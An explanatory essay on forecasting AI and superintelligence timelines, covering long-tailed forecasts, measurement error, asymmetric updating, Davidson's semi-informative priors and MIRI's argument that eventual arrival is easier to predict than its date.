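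The two measures differ because forecasts of AI usually have a long tail of late dates. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, so he would have no reason to be surprised if 2028 passed without it. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

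Ord thinks a single number is a poor summary of a forecast like this, because most people who hear "four years" will understand it as three to five. He divides the same forecast by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later.

A forecast date can also move later without any news about research. If the current term ends in January 2029 and the AI hasn't arrived, the 28% drops out and the other probabilities rise proportionally to total 100%. The next term's share becomes 35/72, or 49%, which puts the new median around the start of 2033. Kokotajlo's date would have moved by more than two years simply because time had passed. Any forecast with a long tail behaves this way until the event happens, so a later date doesn't prove that the forecaster was wrong, though critics often treat it as proof.

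### How much can one year show?

A year of data is often too little to measure a change in pace. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's score on the combined index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. If each model's score typically had an error of 3 points, a rate calculated from two models released a year apart would typically be off by about 4 points a year. Chance could easily make a true rate of 15 look like 10 or 20, but would be very unlikely to make it look like 29. If the models were released three years apart, the typical error would be only about 1.4 points a year.

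More data wouldn't remove every kind of error. METR's result also depended on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and nobody can choose between different assumptions with more scores from the same tests.

In the example with three possibilities, the forecaster knew for certain that the year had been slow. If the measurement were right only 80% of the time, an apparently slow year would lower the chance of a rapid move by 2030 from 0.33 to 0.26, instead of to 0.20. A forecaster should revise less when the measurement is uncertain, whether progress appears slow or fast.

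Forecasters can also overreact to a small miss. When AI fell seven points short of the median prediction on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI noted that different models had together solved 87% of the problems, almost the predicted share. The shortfall might have been chance, and Epoch AI didn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it.

Small errors in a trend still matter because extrapolation magnifies them. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calculated that AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability if the length of task it could complete kept doubling every 170 days. That is between eight and nine doublings, which would take less than three years at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026. AI Futures Project based that revision partly on just three to five months of unexpectedly fast progress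 in coding. The revision may well have been right, but a few slower months could have pushed the forecast date back just as far.

### Do forecasters react more to fast news?

Tadepalli calls people's reactions to the METR report "suspiciously asymmetric" and notes that some people posted about feeling physically ill. If forecasters respond strongly to signs of fast progress and weakly to signs of slow progress, their predicted dates will move earlier even when the evidence as a whole doesn't justify it.

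The size of a reaction can't by itself show whether a forecaster is biased. In the earlier example, a fast year raises the chance of a rapid move by 2030 by about 15 percentage points, while a slow year lowers it by 12. The fast year changes the forecast more because it was a bigger surprise, with a 25% chance compared with 38% for a slow year. An ordinary year, which had a 37% chance, would have raised the forecast slightly, to 0.35. Weighted by their chances, the three new forecasts average 0.33, the same as the original forecast, so the forecaster isn't biased.

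In general, your current forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts you might hold after the news arrives. If you expect to be more confident next year, you should be more confident already. A forecaster who made only half of the proper revision after a slow year would break this rule, and their forecast would rise by an average of about two percentage points a year.

One can test for this bias by checking whether a forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. Lifland revised his median for AGI five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. These runs suggest that the forecasters reacted too little to fast progress and had to keep catching up. The passage of time without AGI should by itself have pushed their medians later. Todd found that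 most of the groups he studied also tended to underestimate progress.

During the slower months of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo also moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI went from 2027 to the end of 2030 within a year, and between April and November, Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. So the charge of asymmetry doesn't fit these two well, though it may fit others who reacted to METR's report.

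Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who reacted strongly were making a revision they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He asks what these people had expected METR to find. But he also worries that some of them went too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Both could be true, since people who have ignored months of evidence may overcorrect when they notice it.

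A forecaster can guard against both errors by deciding beforehand which developments would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, partly because the field has so few settled forecasts that nobody knows whose judgment to trust. For example, they would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. Both triggers would shorten a timeline. A careful forecaster would also add triggers that would lengthen it, such as a year in which companies bought all the chips they had planned to buy but AI's time horizon failed to double.

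### What decades of failure would show

The longer people try to build something and fail, the less likely they are to succeed in the next year. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for this, the rule of succession. If you know nothing about how difficult a task is, and it has failed n times and never succeeded, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1/(n + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to AGI, defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Six more years without success would lower the annual chance only to 1/72.

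Davidson thought these numbers were too high, because the rule starts from an absurd assumption. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Its result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each month is an attempt, the chance of success within the first ten years rises to 99%.

He therefore replaced the rule with a more flexible one. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

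1/(N + n/v)

The number v describes how sure the forecaster was of the initial chance, and a larger v makes the forecast change less in response to new evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example in which the annual chance starts at 1/100. After 100 years of failure, it falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

Davidson based his initial chance of about 1/300, with v equal to 1, on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. The 64 years of failure lowered this to 1/364, a fall of less than a fifth. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was only weak evidence that it was far away. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

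Under the same formula, a short delay should change the forecast of someone who expects AGI soon much more than that of someone who expects it much later. After four years without AGI, a forecaster who started with an annual chance of 1/4 should halve it to 1/8, while one who started with 1/300 should lower it only to 1/304.

Davidson also tried counting attempts by resources instead of years. In one version, every 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI counts as an attempt. A year then contains about 110 attempts if that amount triples and about 41 if it grows by half. If a chip shortage slows progress, there are fewer attempts, so success is less likely that year, but the forecaster also has fewer failures to learn from. This version raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%. His overall estimate, which combined several versions, was 8%, and he considered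 anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

Davidson acknowledged that the method ignores how close AI already is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made its predictions for the next few years too high. By late 2026, with AI speeding up its own development, the omission more likely makes them too low. The method is more useful for judging what a long delay would mean than for predicting what will happen in 2027.

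A delay is also weak evidence against AGI ever arriving. In Davidson's formula, the annual chance of AGI falls towards zero, but so slowly that AGI is still certain to arrive eventually. He had to add separately the possibility that it never arrives, and his central estimate started with a 10% chance that AGI was impossible. With an initial annual chance of 1/300, the 64 years of failure raise that 10% to about 12%. Another century of failure would raise it to only about 15%.

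### Predicting arrival without a date

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence say that its arrival is easier to predict than its date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have written that it "will eventually be built", though they cannot confidently name a year. A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

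Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI distinguish easy predictions from hard ones in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. According to MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later.

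These examples are good evidence that dates are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that arrival is easy to predict, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose technologies that worked, and people tend to forget the ones that never did. MIRI also mentions fusion power, which has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. Fusion may still succeed, but it shows that people can keep confidently predicting eventual success after almost any delay, which makes the prediction hard to test.

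A better argument is that AI researchers have a good record of overcoming obstacles. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how AI struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from one of a car, until a new neural network transformed the field in 2012. Computers then beat the best human players at Go and learned to hold a conversation. If another obstacle appears, researchers will work on it, and there are many more researchers now than in 2012. Yudkowsky guesses that superintelligence will take at most two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

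Someone who accepts this argument thinks superintelligence is almost certain to arrive, whether the goal is near, the goal is distant or returns are weak. If the chance of it ever arriving were 98% in all three cases, a slow year could change the expected date but would leave that chance at 98%. To lower it, a forecaster would need a fourth hypothesis, in which superintelligence never arrives, and a reason to think slow progress makes that hypothesis more likely.

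Thorstad's objections don't provide such a hypothesis, because they concern how fast AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor do when they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible. But they also say their view doesn't depend on slow progress in AI capabilities, so a slow year would be little evidence for it.

The argument from past obstacles assumes that people keep trying. Much of the field gave up in the late 1980s when its methods stopped working, but MIRI thinks the industry is now too large and too well funded to do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one exception, which is that humanity could decide to forbid the research, and they wrote their book to argue that it should.
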